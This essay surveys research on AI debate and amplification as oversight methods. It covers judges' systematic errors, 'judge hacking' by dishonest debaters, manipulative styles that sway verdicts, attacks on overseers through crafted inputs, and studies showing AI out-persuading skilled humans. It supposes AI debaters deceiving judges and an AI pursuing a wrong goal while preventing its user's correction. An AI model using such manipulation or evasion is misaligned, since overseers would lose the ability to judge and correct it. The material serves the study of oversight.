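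The list was also not very good. For the twelve questions that GPT-4 had answered incorrectly, experts thought only 39% of the list's suggestions were likely to lead a layperson toward the right answer. AI critiques did help people find hidden flaws in the earlier experiment on summaries, but there a critique named one specific problem in a short text the reader had in front of them. A suggestion to read about exceptions to the hearsay rule leaves the reader to do nearly all of the research and reasoning. The comparison is loose, because law and surgery are harder than summaries, but it fits the idea that help works best when it narrows down what people have to judge.

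Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with an AI model answered questions better than either the people or the model could alone. On the general-knowledge questions, people were most accurate when they didn't talk to the model at all, and each additional message was associated with lower odds of a correct answer. This pattern didn't appear on questions about long stories, which participants had no time to read in full. The pattern may partly reflect that people ask more about hard questions, but it also fits a simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and trusting the model when you don't. This strategy can produce better results than the person or the model alone, even if nobody notices a single model error. Once the model is more reliable than the person on every question, the strategy means always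 trusting the model.

In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, with 192 people and an older model, the model alone got 75% right. People who chatted with it got 69%, and people who also saw a short argument for each answer got 73%. A test that compares debate only with an adviser who is wrong half the time can't show whether judges would do better by simply trusting the model, because blindly trusting that adviser would score 50%. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which human judges using an oversight method had done better than human judges advised by a leading AI model that argued for the answer it chose.

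### Short claims and shifting meanings

Debates make claims short so that people can judge them, but short claims are often vague. In the physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran in 2019, a debater had 250 characters, or about 40 words, for a claim and the two to four statements supporting it. The team found it very difficult to refer precisely to unfamiliar concepts in so little space. If an opponent attacked a claim, the dishonest debater could say they had meant something else, choosing whichever meaning suited that part of the argument.

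Researchers testing debate wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, but in the early free-form debates, even very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour weren't reliable. In one debate about melting ice, a debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest opponent stalled by asking what "varying" meant and then adding a new question. An honest physicist might well have asked for the same clarification, so the judge could hardly hold it against the opponent.

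Several promising questions turned out to be underspecified, and a different answer was quite reasonable. The team noticed this only when they were constructing dishonest arguments for the answers they had thought were wrong.

Ambiguity raises $q$ without raising the person's own error rate. If a claim is true in one sense and false in another, a judge can correctly check the true sense and still approve a claim that the argument uses in the false sense. More careful judges won't fix this. Cross-examination, which forces debaters to settle on a meaning early, seemed to help in the physics debates.

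A leaf claim can even be harder to judge than the argument it came from, because the argument shows how precise the claim has to be. Suppose the state grant in the budget report is secure after all, and the dispute has narrowed to the statement "Pension costs grow about 3% a year." The judge sees 3.4% in the pension fund's figures and approves the statement, which is a fair description when read by itself. But pensions cost the city $500 million this year, and over the next ten years the difference between 3% and 3.4% growth adds up to about $133 million, which is more than the entire $90 million surplus. The judge would need to read the full argument to see that 0.4 percentage points matter.

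Barnes and colleagues supplied the missing context by giving the judge the text of all the earlier rounds and asking them to concentrate on the last one. This makes the judge's task longer again. It also brings back a problem from the free-form debates, where dishonest debaters often framed the question misleadingly and then made only true claims within that framing. Honest debaters who spent their time attacking the framing seemed to do worse than those who made their own case.

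The debaters could instead put the necessary context into the claim. If the claim were "Pension costs grow by at most 3.2% a year", the judge would look at the same figures and reject it, without having to know why the limit matters. But somebody has to work out that limit, and Bob has to insist on it before the debate reaches the leaf.

### Measuring leaf accuracy directly

To measure how reliably people judge the end of a debate, researchers would need leaf claims that come from real debates and are already known to be true or false. Some judges would see only the claim and its evidence, others would also see the earlier rounds, and others would judge the entire argument at once, all with the same amount of time. Many people would have to judge each claim, because an average accuracy of 95% could come from scattered mistakes, which a majority vote mostly fixes, or from systematic errors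 on 5% of the claims, which a debater could seek out every time.

Zhang and colleagues propose a study comparing three ways for people to judge a claim: reviewing the whole claim once, making small checks of evidence already laid out, and making small checks while asking the AI for evidence as they go. The researchers would record every check to tell whether a person went wrong because the evidence was missing or despite having it.

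*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five collections of long answers in which experts confirmed the reasoning or identified the mistakes. The collections are suitable for testing how accurately people judge claims, but so far the researchers have used them only to test AI models. For law, surgery and Lojban, the experts labeled individual sentences, and about 4,000 of these come from questions they considered reliable. The researchers point out that most studies of oversight record only whether the judge reached the right verdict, not whether the judge found the flaw. One of their tests consists of arguments that reach the correct verdict on a program but give a faulty explanation, which would count as a success in an ordinary debate experiment. Even the experts sometimes disagreed about whether a sentence was flawed. The researchers leave out sentences on which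 no majority of experts agreed, but the judge of a debate has to decide those too.

The closest thing to a direct measurement is a set of 2020 experiments that Zhang and colleagues describe briefly. Each judge saw only one step of an argument. The method caught some invalid arguments, but judgments of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

A convincing experiment would also have to be large, since judges in the physics debates often had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf claim. To show with 95% confidence that people misjudge a certain kind of claim less than 1% of the time, researchers would need about 300 judgments without a mistake. The claims would have to be ones that a debater trying to win would choose, since people may be far more accurate on claims picked at random.

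## Human errors that debaters can steer toward

Asking more people corrects random errors but not systematic ones. If each person who reads the state grant agreement has a 10% chance of misreading the end date, independently of everyone else, a majority of five readers gets it right 99.1% of the time. But if "year six" refers to the state's fiscal year and none of the readers know this, they will all get the date wrong, no matter how many of them there are.

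The difference also matters in training, because random errors largely cancel out, while a systematic error always pushes the model the same way, so the model learns it as if it were part of the task. Psychologists have documented many systematic errors. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, mentions several that affect the human feedback used to train AI systems. Adding an irrelevant option can change which of two others people prefer, a number they have just seen can skew their estimates, and they often stop searching once they find something that seems good enough.

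### One percent of a million questions

Suppose the debaters could lead a judge to any of a million questions, and the judge always gets 99% of them right and always gets the other 1% wrong. This judge would look excellent on a test of randomly chosen questions. But the judge always gets 10,000 of the questions wrong, and a debater may need only one of them. The debater doesn't have to know beforehand which ones they are. Trying 500 questions at random gives a 99% chance of hitting at least one, and training rewards the debater each time it wins that way. Eventually the judge could be wrong in every debate without becoming any worse at answering questions.

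The opponent also influences where the debate goes, so the danger depends on who is lying. If Alice is honest and her argument has 1,000 steps, a dishonest Bob can challenge any of them. A judge who wrongly rejects 1% of true steps would reject about ten of hers, and the chance that the judge would accept all 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. If Alice is lying, an honest Bob can challenge any false step, so she needs the judge to wrongly approve every one. But one false step can be enough to reach a false conclusion, and then Bob has no other step to attack.

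*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, argues on theoretical grounds that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they consider it crucial that a judge is accurate even in the worst case, across all the claims an adversary can steer the debate toward. Neither average accuracy nor experiments with assigned statements can measure this worst-case accuracy.

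An opponent can still offer some protection. The 2026 rerun of the pixel experiment, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, varied how strongly the players optimized their choice of pixels against a fixed judge. The judge's accuracy fell as a lone adviser became more capable, but in debates it stayed about the same. However, the players couldn't choose their own claims or wording.

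### Letting Bob overturn some of the answers

The theorems about debate don't solve this problem, because they show that a debate reaches the same result as a much longer procedure in which people answer every question. If people's answers would lead that procedure to a wrong result, the debate will reach the wrong result too.

In a May 2025 post for UK AISI, Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate and then at the institute, proposed a way to tolerate some errors without knowing where they are. It starts from the assumption that the human oracle $H$ is wrong on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions:

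$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}[H(x) \text{ is wrong}] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability distribution over questions $x$. Irving hopes that researchers can use other means to deal with the human mistakes they already know about.

Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob also chooses a classifier, a rule that marks every possible question as accepted or rejected. If the debate reaches a rejected question, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. The only restriction is that he can reject at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, as measured by $\mu$.

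Suppose people are wrong on 1% of questions and this rule lets Bob reject 1%. He could reject exactly the questions they get wrong and fill in the right answers. So if Alice beats a Bob who plays perfectly, her conclusion would hold with every human error corrected. If the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives whichever fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers Bob changes.

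But Bob can also overturn correct answers. Suppose Alice says the city's budget report is unsound because the state grant ends after year six. Her whole case depends on page 287, so Bob rejects the one question about that page, and she loses even though she is right. To win, she would need to show the same thing from many other sources.

This can be far stricter than the earlier requirement of a stable decomposition. Take the claim that 66 of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, which 17 wrong answers would overturn. If $\mu$ is spread evenly over 1,000 questions, including one about each paper, an $\varepsilon$ of 1% lets Bob change ten answers, and Alice wins. If $\mu$ is spread evenly over 10,000 questions, the same $\varepsilon$ lets him change 100, which is enough to change the answer about every paper, even though the evidence is the same.

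### A saved copy of Bob

Bob's classifier has to cover every question that could possibly come up, so he can't write it down. Irving suggests using an AI as the classifier instead:

1. The debaters receive the question they will argue about.
2. The verifier saves a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff.
3. The verifier draws random questions from $\mu$ and asks Cliff which of them to reject, to make sure he doesn't reject too many.
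4. Alice and Bob debate. Whenever they reach a question for the human oracle, the verifier asks Cliff whether to reject it. If he says yes, Bob can set the answer.

The verifier resets Cliff to the same snapshot before every question, so he can't change his standards as the debate develops. Alice and Bob know what Cliff will do, and Alice can try to avoid arguments that depend on answers he would reject. Step 3 requires no human judgments, because only Cliff has to answer the sample questions.

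Cliff has the hard job, and may need to work out a great deal before the debate starts. Irving would prefer to build the classifier gradually during the debate, but isn't sure how. Different branches of an argument can lead to the same question, so Bob can't simply divide his allowance among them.

Another difficulty is that debaters with limited computing power can only account for sets of errors that they can describe efficiently. A general tendency, such as trusting longer answers, might be easy enough to describe, but thousands of unrelated misconceptions might not be. Irving thinks it may still be possible to prove something useful about such debaters, but isn't confident.

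### Ordinary questions and the questions debaters produce

It is also unclear which questions $\mu$ should cover. Irving contrasts a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, with the induced distribution, the questions that reach people once trained debaters play well. People might get only one in 1,000 ordinary questions wrong, but if debaters always steer toward that one, people will be wrong every time. A low error rate on natural questions therefore isn't enough for safety.

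If Bob's allowance applies to the natural distribution, he can freely reject strange questions because they are very rare in it. This would stop Alice from winning with a lie that depends on such questions, but it would also defeat an honest Alice whose argument needs them. An AI explaining a new scientific theory, for example, may well have to ask people things nobody has asked before.

If the allowance applies to the questions that trained debaters choose, Bob can overturn only a small share of the answers that matter in real debates, so honest arguments have a better chance. But people must then be right about nearly all of those questions, and training may push debaters toward the ones people get wrong.

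A practical advantage of the induced distribution is that researchers can always observe it by running the trained debaters, whereas they may not know the natural distribution. They could collect 10,000 questions from real debates and study how well people answer them, but the result would apply only to the debaters at that stage of training, because further training could move the debates toward whatever errors remained. With either distribution, the bound on human error is still an assumption.

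### How to choose $\varepsilon$

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, asked Irving how anyone could verify $\varepsilon$ by experiment. Many of the questions we would want people to answer have no independent source of correct answers to compare theirs with.

Irving gave two partial solutions. More resources sometimes produce more accurate answers, for instance when a team of experts spends much longer on a question. If researchers also know $\mu$, they can learn something about $\varepsilon$ by comparing these answers with ordinary ones. This would catch mistakes caused by haste or lack of expertise, but not mistakes that the experts also make.

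The other option is for researchers to raise $\varepsilon$ until the AI system can no longer make progress on a task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. Irving admits that this "isn't amazing". The largest $\varepsilon$ at which the system is still useful may give too little protection. If people get 3% of the questions wrong and the system stops being useful when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1%, the researchers would settle on about 1% and couldn't tell from this procedure that it was too low.

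Dai also asked which kinds of questions have arguments that survive such errors, and offered an analogy that suggests a pessimistic answer. In the analogy, the human oracle is replaced by a box that always correctly determines whether a computer program will eventually stop, which no algorithm can do in general. Alice and Bob are debating whether one particular program stops, and Alice can't prove it herself. The box's answers about that program and related ones are a tiny fraction of its answers about all possible programs. Bob can therefore reject all the relevant answers, and Alice loses even though they are all correct.

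Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and asked whether Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the question. In the protocol with Cliff, he does. Irving's reply dealt only with how to set $\varepsilon$, so this objection still stands. One could restrict $\mu$ to questions about the topic under debate, so that the relevant answers make up a larger share of it. But people would then have to be reliable on every topic debated, including the ones they understand worst, rather than only on average across topics.

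Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that human error needs a much more complex theory. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed. Fatigue mostly causes random errors, but manipulation can cause very predictable ones. Irving's model can account for this if a "question" includes everything the judge has read, but then a debater can create a new question just by changing the wording.

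### Four ways to manipulate a judge

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, by Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University, tested how much presentation alone can change people's verdicts. The researchers used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each model spoke three times, first to describe the case, then to argue and then to rebut. The models could interpret the evidence differently but weren't allowed to invent any. The judges hadn't read the original story.

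For each story, the researchers made one ordinary debate and 16 in which one side used a manipulative style, or 68 debates in total. The side accusing the culprit used this style in some debates, and the other side used it in others. After exclusions, 369 people each judged one debate and received a 50-cent bonus if they named the culprit.

On average, a manipulation shifted verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). People chose the side that spoke first 67% of the time when it used the manipulation and 50% of the time when its opponent did.

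| Manipulation | What it exploits | Shift toward the manipulative side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | People take length for quality | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | People give too much weight to what they read first | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Technical language sounds credible | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | People overlook faulty logic | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

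None of the four manipulations had a statistically significant effect by itself. The researchers had planned for only 80 people to judge each one, so the experiment couldn't show whether any worked better than the others.

Two features of the experiment may have made the effect larger. Before showing the manipulated debates to people, the researchers tested them on six AI models and kept only the debates that changed at least one model's verdict in the intended direction and no model's verdict in the other. More importantly, they left the opponent's speeches as they were in the ordinary debate, so nobody pointed out the manipulation. A real opponent could have told the judge that a technical term added nothing or that an inference didn't follow.

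Pointing out the bias might help. The 88 participants who later correctly identified the biased side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they may simply have been more careful readers, and they made up only 30% of those who saw a manipulated debate.

However, the manipulations were fairly crude. The researchers told the models which style to use and gave them no information about the individual judge. A debater trained on thousands of human verdicts could find styles that work much better on people.

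Judges were also more accurate when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). There were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so some of this gap could come from two of the stories being harder. But order effects would be easy to correct for by showing each order to half of the judges.

Manipulative styles like these can help either side. If both debaters write too much and use jargon, their advantages may roughly cancel, although the judge will have a worse debate to read. But a mistaken belief about the subject favors one side. If everyone misreads the grant agreement, only the debater defending the wrong date benefits, and swapping the speakers or limiting speech length won't correct this.

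Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to check the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. They note that similar aids have made decisions by different court judges more consistent. However, greater consistency mainly reduces random error, and it wouldn't correct a mistake that all the judges share, such as misreading the same document. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This suggests that what judges pay attention to matters, but it is unclear whether telling them to focus on physical evidence would make them more accurate.

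### Debate by jury

In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) proposes a jury of several people as a partial remedy for judge hacking. A jury can remove systematic errors as well as random ones if its members' systematic errors differ.

Take five jurors, each of whom always gets 1% of the million reachable questions wrong. A debater can fool one juror on 10,000 questions, but to win a majority vote, it has to find a question that at least three of them get wrong. If the jurors' errors are independent, the chance of this for any given question is

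$$\binom{5}{3}(0.01)^3(0.99)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.01)^4(0.99) + (0.01)^5 \approx 0.00001,$$

so only about ten such questions remain. Now suppose that half of each juror's errors are ones that all the jurors share. Each juror is still right 99% of the time, but a debater can fool the whole jury on 5,000 questions.

| Jurors | Questions a majority gets wrong, independent errors | Same, if half of each juror's errors are shared |
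|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 298 | 5,075 |
| 5 | 10 | 5,001 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 5,000 |

Seven jurors would probably leave a debater nothing to exploit if their errors were independent, and this would require only seven human judgments instead of one. But when jurors share errors, adding more beyond the first three makes almost no difference, and even ten remaining exploitable questions are too many if a debater can find them.

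A jury can also do worse than a single judge. Voudouris warns that when people share a bias, combining their verdicts can amplify the error. Suppose, for example, that a misleading question fools 60% of people. A single judge gets it right 40% of the time, a majority of five only 32%, and a majority of 101 about 2%.

Requiring a unanimous vote to accept a claim would make lying harder, since one juror without the blind spot could stop a false claim. But it would also let any juror block a true one. If five jurors each wrongly reject 1% of true claims, independently of one another, the jury would reject 4.9% of them. Bob would have nearly five times as many true steps to attack in a long honest argument as he would with a single judge. Unanimity also wouldn't help with errors that everyone shares.

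Voting improved people's verdicts in Carro and colleagues' experiments, but the debaters there hadn't learned where those groups went wrong. The researchers also ran juries of AI models, telling each model to hold either a right or a wrong general view of the topic. When all the jurors were copies of one model and most had the wrong view, voting usually failed to correct the majority's error, and seven jurors did no better than three.

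Discussion helped only when the jurors differed. In juries of seven identical models, 16.5% of jurors in a correct minority gave up their answer during discussion, while only 8.6% of those in an incorrect minority switched to the correct answer. In juries of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Jurors in the mixed juries were also assigned different personalities, so it's unclear which kind of diversity mattered.

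A human jury whose members make different mistakes is harder to assemble. Choosing people from different countries and professions should help with errors that come from their backgrounds, but the jurors may still all be impressed by long answers or misled by the same confusing sentence. Choosing jurors by the mistakes they actually make would require knowing the correct answers to difficult questions. Drawing a new jury at random from a large pool for each debate would be simpler. Debaters could no longer learn the weaknesses of five particular people, but they could still learn the mistakes that most people in the pool share.

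## Inputs that make the overseer fail, and security amplification

Adding jurors doesn't help against an input that would mislead all of them. In October 2016 Paul Christiano suggested protecting against such inputs by dividing a task among people so finely that none of them sees the whole of what would mislead them. He called the goal security amplification.

Christiano expected some inputs to make even a sensible person behave surprisingly badly, such as a threat, a trick or a message that triggers a bug in the software displaying the questions. He worried about these more than about ordinary misreadings. His later post *Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a series of messages that makes someone stop cooperating with the person they are supposed to help. An AI that imitates people would probably be vulnerable to the same attacks, and training that rewards an AI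 for human approval can find them.

### Multiplying the attacker's work

Christiano measures an overseer's security by how hard it is to find an input on which the overseer "fails to do even roughly what we want". He prefers this to counting bad inputs. Even if only one input in a trillion is bad, an attacker will find one immediately if all the bad ones contain the same well-known phrase. The number of bad inputs hardly matters if finding one would take longer than any attacker has.

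Security amplification combines many copies of an overseer into a group that is much harder to attack. Researchers then train an AI to give the group's answers, build a new group from copies of that AI, and repeat. Each round has to multiply the attacker's work. Suppose an attacker needs a million tries to find an input that makes one person fail. After four rounds, the attacker needs $10^{18}$ tries if each round multiplies that number by 1,000, but only five million if each round adds a million.

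Security amplification doesn't require the AI to become more capable. Capability amplification means getting a group to answer harder questions than its members could, which the experiments with puzzles and book summaries attempted. Christiano expected the same methods to improve both, but a group could solve much harder problems than its members and still give in to the same threat as any of them.

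Reliability amplification deals with random failures. In Christiano's example, he has an irresistible urge to watch the world burn one day in a million, and a group of his copies should fail this way only one day in a billion. The copies will rarely have the urge at the same time, so the others can overrule the one who does. But if a clever argument would persuade him to sabotage the project, it would also persuade all ten members of a group of copies who were shown it.

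The method needs people who are already fairly secure, since it probably can't make an overseer secure if it often fails on random inputs. It also removes only the weaknesses that come from people, and training can add others. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. The researchers trained an opponent using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against KataGo.

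### Meta-execution

Christiano proposes a method called meta-execution, in which people work with short messages. These messages contain pointers, which stand for other messages or for copies of the person. Someone who receives a message sees its text but not what the pointers stand for. They can open a pointer, create a new copy of themselves, send a question to a copy, or write a reply and finish.

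In the budget debate, the work might go like this:

1. A person receives the question "Does [A] promise money for every year in which [B] relies on it?" They don't know that A is a grant agreement and B a forecast.
2. They ask one copy for the last year in which [A] promises money, and another for the last year in which [B] relies on it. The replies are [C] and [D].
3. They ask a third copy whether [C] is earlier than [D]. This copy opens both pointers, sees the numbers 6 and 10, and answers yes.
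4. The person replies that the agreement doesn't cover every year.

Other copies find the year in the agreement by dividing its text in the same way. Christiano suggests that every task can eventually be broken down into yes-or-no questions. Even to read a number, a copy can ask whether the number is zero and whether it is even. The first person gets a budget of perhaps a billion operations and must share it with everyone they ask.

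What each person sees depends partly on the original input, which an attacker may control, and partly on how the others chose to process it. These people try not to show one another anything dangerous, so an attacker also has to get past their precautions.

### A phrase, an argument and an intuition

Christiano tried the idea on three imagined weaknesses. In the simplest, a person fails whenever they read the phrase "not playing solitaire", and nobody knows this. If a message contains the phrase, meta-execution can give each word to a different copy of the person. Other copies then work out what the sentence means from descriptions such as "the assertion that [x] has property [y]", so the group may understand the sentence without anyone reading it.

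The attacker now has to get members of the group to write the phrase to one another. The members can make this difficult by varying their wording at random, even though they don't know which phrase is dangerous. They will still sometimes write it by accident. If the group writes 100,000 messages, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of containing the phrase, about one run in 10,000 will go wrong. These failures are random, so reliability amplification can reduce them further. But if the dangerous phrase is as common as "one more", Christiano thinks there is probably no way to help.

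Splitting up words doesn't protect anyone from an unreasonably compelling argument, which convinces people without giving them a good reason to believe its conclusion. Somebody eventually has to evaluate the argument, but meta-execution lets them do this more abstractly, by asking whether [x] follows from [a] and [b] and then looking at a record of the steps that led the group to accept the conclusion. Christiano's test is whether someone who fully understood how they were persuaded would still think they should have been.

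If a bad argument survives this review, either a single step contains something misleading or the record itself is misleading. The group can break the step down further in the first case and review the review in the second. Christiano worries that an attacker could find an argument that convinces people at every level, however many reviews they add. The difficulty of finding this argument would then limit the security of every later group.

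He struggled to think of a plausible example, and suggested that an argument that passes every review may be convincing for good reasons. His difficulty isn't very reassuring, since the attacker may be much better at arguing than he is. A shared mistake can also survive every review. If everyone thinks "year six" means the sixth calendar year, they will approve the argument about the grant, then the record of its steps, then the review of that record.

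Other judgments rest on intuitions that people can't break into smaller steps, such as an immediate reaction to a strange thought experiment. An attacker could make a whole decision depend on that reaction. To guard against this, the group can ask about many variations of the case, look for reasons why intuition might be unreliable there, and treat the reaction as only one piece of evidence.

If the reaction stays the same through all of this, Christiano isn't sure why we should call it a vulnerability. But a stable intuition can be wrong. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Most people feel that switching to the remaining door makes no difference, and changing the prize or the color of the doors won't change their minds. Switching doubles the chance of winning, from 1/3 to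 2/3. A group that treated the intuition as evidence and then did the calculation would find the mistake, but this works only when there is something to calculate.

### Safe people in an unsafe group

A group can do something harmful even if nobody in it has seen an attack. Christiano gives the example of splitting "What should I do?" into "What does the user want?" and "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions sound harmless, but if the answer to the first is slightly wrong, the group will look for the best way to pursue the wrong goal, which may include preventing the user from correcting it. Christiano thinks the group should instead ask what to do given its best guess about the user's values, which leaves it a reason to check the guess. Good intentions and common sense aren't enough to avoid this danger, because the people in the group have to know about it in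 advance.

In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best arguments that his approach would fail. According to *Prize for probable problems*, $3,000 went to Eric Langlois for an objection to meta-execution. Langlois pointed out that people passing messages in this way can carry out any computation, since one message can hold a program's data and another can record which step comes next. An attacker might therefore hide a program in the input and get the group to run it, while each person sees only a harmless-looking step such as copying a symbol.

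Langlois compared this to return-oriented programming, in which hackers take over a program without adding any code, by stringing together harmless fragments already in the program. He acknowledged that a group able to run any program won't necessarily run one it finds in its input, but he suspected that any group flexible enough to be useful would be hard to keep from doing so. William Saunders, who later led the experiments on critiques of summaries, added that people who see very little may also find it harder to notice such an attack, so protecting individuals this way could make the group less secure.

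Christiano later added a note to his 2016 proposal saying that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still considered the basic approach to security amplification plausible. In the discussion of the prize, he also said that an earlier comment had forced him to lower his goals for security amplification.

### Counting what a person can see

According to Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, most descriptions of amplification use a high-bandwidth overseer, a person who spends between 15 minutes and a day on a task and can look at anything relevant. An attack that works on one copy of this overseer can spread to others through its answers. FAR.AI similarly warns that a single bad sub-question could "infect" the rest of the tree. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a set small enough for researchers to search for attacks, and everything else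 stays behind pointers.

This works only if people can break every question down into pieces that are simpler than the simplest attack. Christiano defines the complexity of a question $Q$ as

$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q),$$

where $\mu(Q)$ is the chance that a person picking questions at random would pick $Q$. He assumes that half the time they choose a random question and then one of the $N$ sub-questions that come up in answering it. A sub-question $Q'$ that comes up under several larger questions $Q_i$ then has a probability of at least

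$$\mu(Q') \ge \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i).$$

Suppose each question has 16 sub-questions. If a sub-question $Q'$ could have come from more than 32 equally likely questions, it is more probable than any of them, and therefore simpler. "When did [a] happen?" easily meets this condition, because it comes up in asking whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression, whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu, and so on. Christiano is sure this isn't the right definition of complexity, but it shows how splitting a question can remove the detail an attack needs.

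Christiano would feel fairly safe if people saw only questions simple enough to turn up within $10^8$ random picks. He would feel unsafe at $10^{30}$, and isn't sure where in between attacks would start to appear. Ten people who each try a question every 30 seconds can test about two million a year, so testing $10^8$ would take them 50 years. But he thinks people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as people testing at random, so the same ten people could do an equivalent search in between three weeks and five years.

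Saunders translates these numbers into amounts of text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^8$ combinations of two words and $10^{28}$ of seven. The table applies this calculation to the budget report, assuming somebody spends 30 seconds on every possible input.

| What one person may see | Possible inputs | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| Two years, each from 1 to 99 | 9,801 | 82 hours |
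| Any two words | $10^8$ | 400 working years |
| Any seven words | $10^{28}$ | $4 \times 10^{22}$ working years |
| Any 14 words | $10^{56}$ | $4 \times 10^{50}$ working years |

The person who only compares the numbers 6 and 10 is easy to protect, because one tester could try every possible pair in about two weeks. But somebody has to get those numbers from the agreement, which might contain a 14-word sentence like "Payments under this agreement shall cease at the close of the sixth fiscal year." Ordinary English is much more predictable than random words, and Saunders estimates that ten words of it correspond to about $10^8$ possibilities, but an attacker doesn't have to write ordinary English.

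If people see only two words at a time, 400 years of work is feasible, because 10,000 people could do it in about two weeks. They could also write down an answer to each of the 100 million inputs, and Saunders points out that this table could then replace the human overseer completely. People would make all the human judgments in the scheme before the AI started work, and several people could check each entry. Any doubt that enough copies of a lookup table could do a task therefore applies equally to a low-bandwidth overseer.

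### What gets lost in small pieces

There are good reasons to doubt that people who each see only a fragment of a task can together do it well. Someone who sees only the words "fiscal year" from a grant agreement has to report that a fiscal year may differ from a calendar year, without knowing that the question is about a ten-year forecast. Many skills also seem to depend on seeing the whole. A translator who can turn a French sentence into English may be able to use that ability only on a whole sentence. Translators who see only fragments have to fall back on explicit rules, and Christiano writes that the group may end up with advice like consulting a dictionary.

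Christiano accepts this loss and calls the result an "impoverished overseer", who can answer only the billion most common questions. He hopes that enough copies of this overseer could still reason their way to almost anything and learn to use outside help, including human translators. In a few rounds of an informal game, two debaters argued about what was in a picture, starting with "It's a cat" and moving to its pointy ears, then the angle between two lines, and finally a single pixel that the judge could look at. Christiano thought the honest player could win quite easily, which suggests that people can break at least some kinds of perception into smaller steps.

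Wei Dai won half of the prize money for arguing that the loss also affects the scheme's safety. To help someone, a person has to understand what a request means, guess what the user would object to, and decide when to check with them. People can't fully explain how they do this, any more than they can explain how they translate. An overseer who sees only fragments may take requests too literally without noticing that they are ambiguous. For instance, if a user asks an AI to make them money, it may not realize that they would object to it robbing a bank.

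The overseer could learn these things from outside experts, but Dai thinks the experts would face the same problem. If they see whole situations, an attack can reach them, and if they see only fragments, they can't apply what they know. Christiano replied that he most wants to rule out an AI deceiving or disempowering its user. He hopes that an AI which reliably avoids both would give the user a chance to correct other mistakes, such as misunderstanding a request. This still requires people to recognize deception from fragments.

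Saunders became more nervous about the approach after working through it. With a low-bandwidth overseer, people first have to work out explicitly how to reason in small steps, and the AI learns those steps instead of learning to reason by watching people. Each step then needs very little human work, but someone has to do a great deal of difficult thinking beforehand.

### How easily AI can move people

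Overseers who are easier to influence need more of this protection. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people in which leading AI models changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included the top tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them had two four-hour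 sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group. In another experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much in real charity donations as professional canvassers did.

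Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and speeds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Limiting what people read therefore seems to protect them somewhat, but the restricted AI still moved views by almost ten points. Its messages of about 50 words were also far longer than anything a low-bandwidth overseer would see.

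Persuading someone to support a policy is different from making them approve a false claim. The participants weren't checking anything, and no opponent replied to the AI as one would in a debate. But LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that an earlier study found the most persuasive AI arguments tended to be the least accurate.

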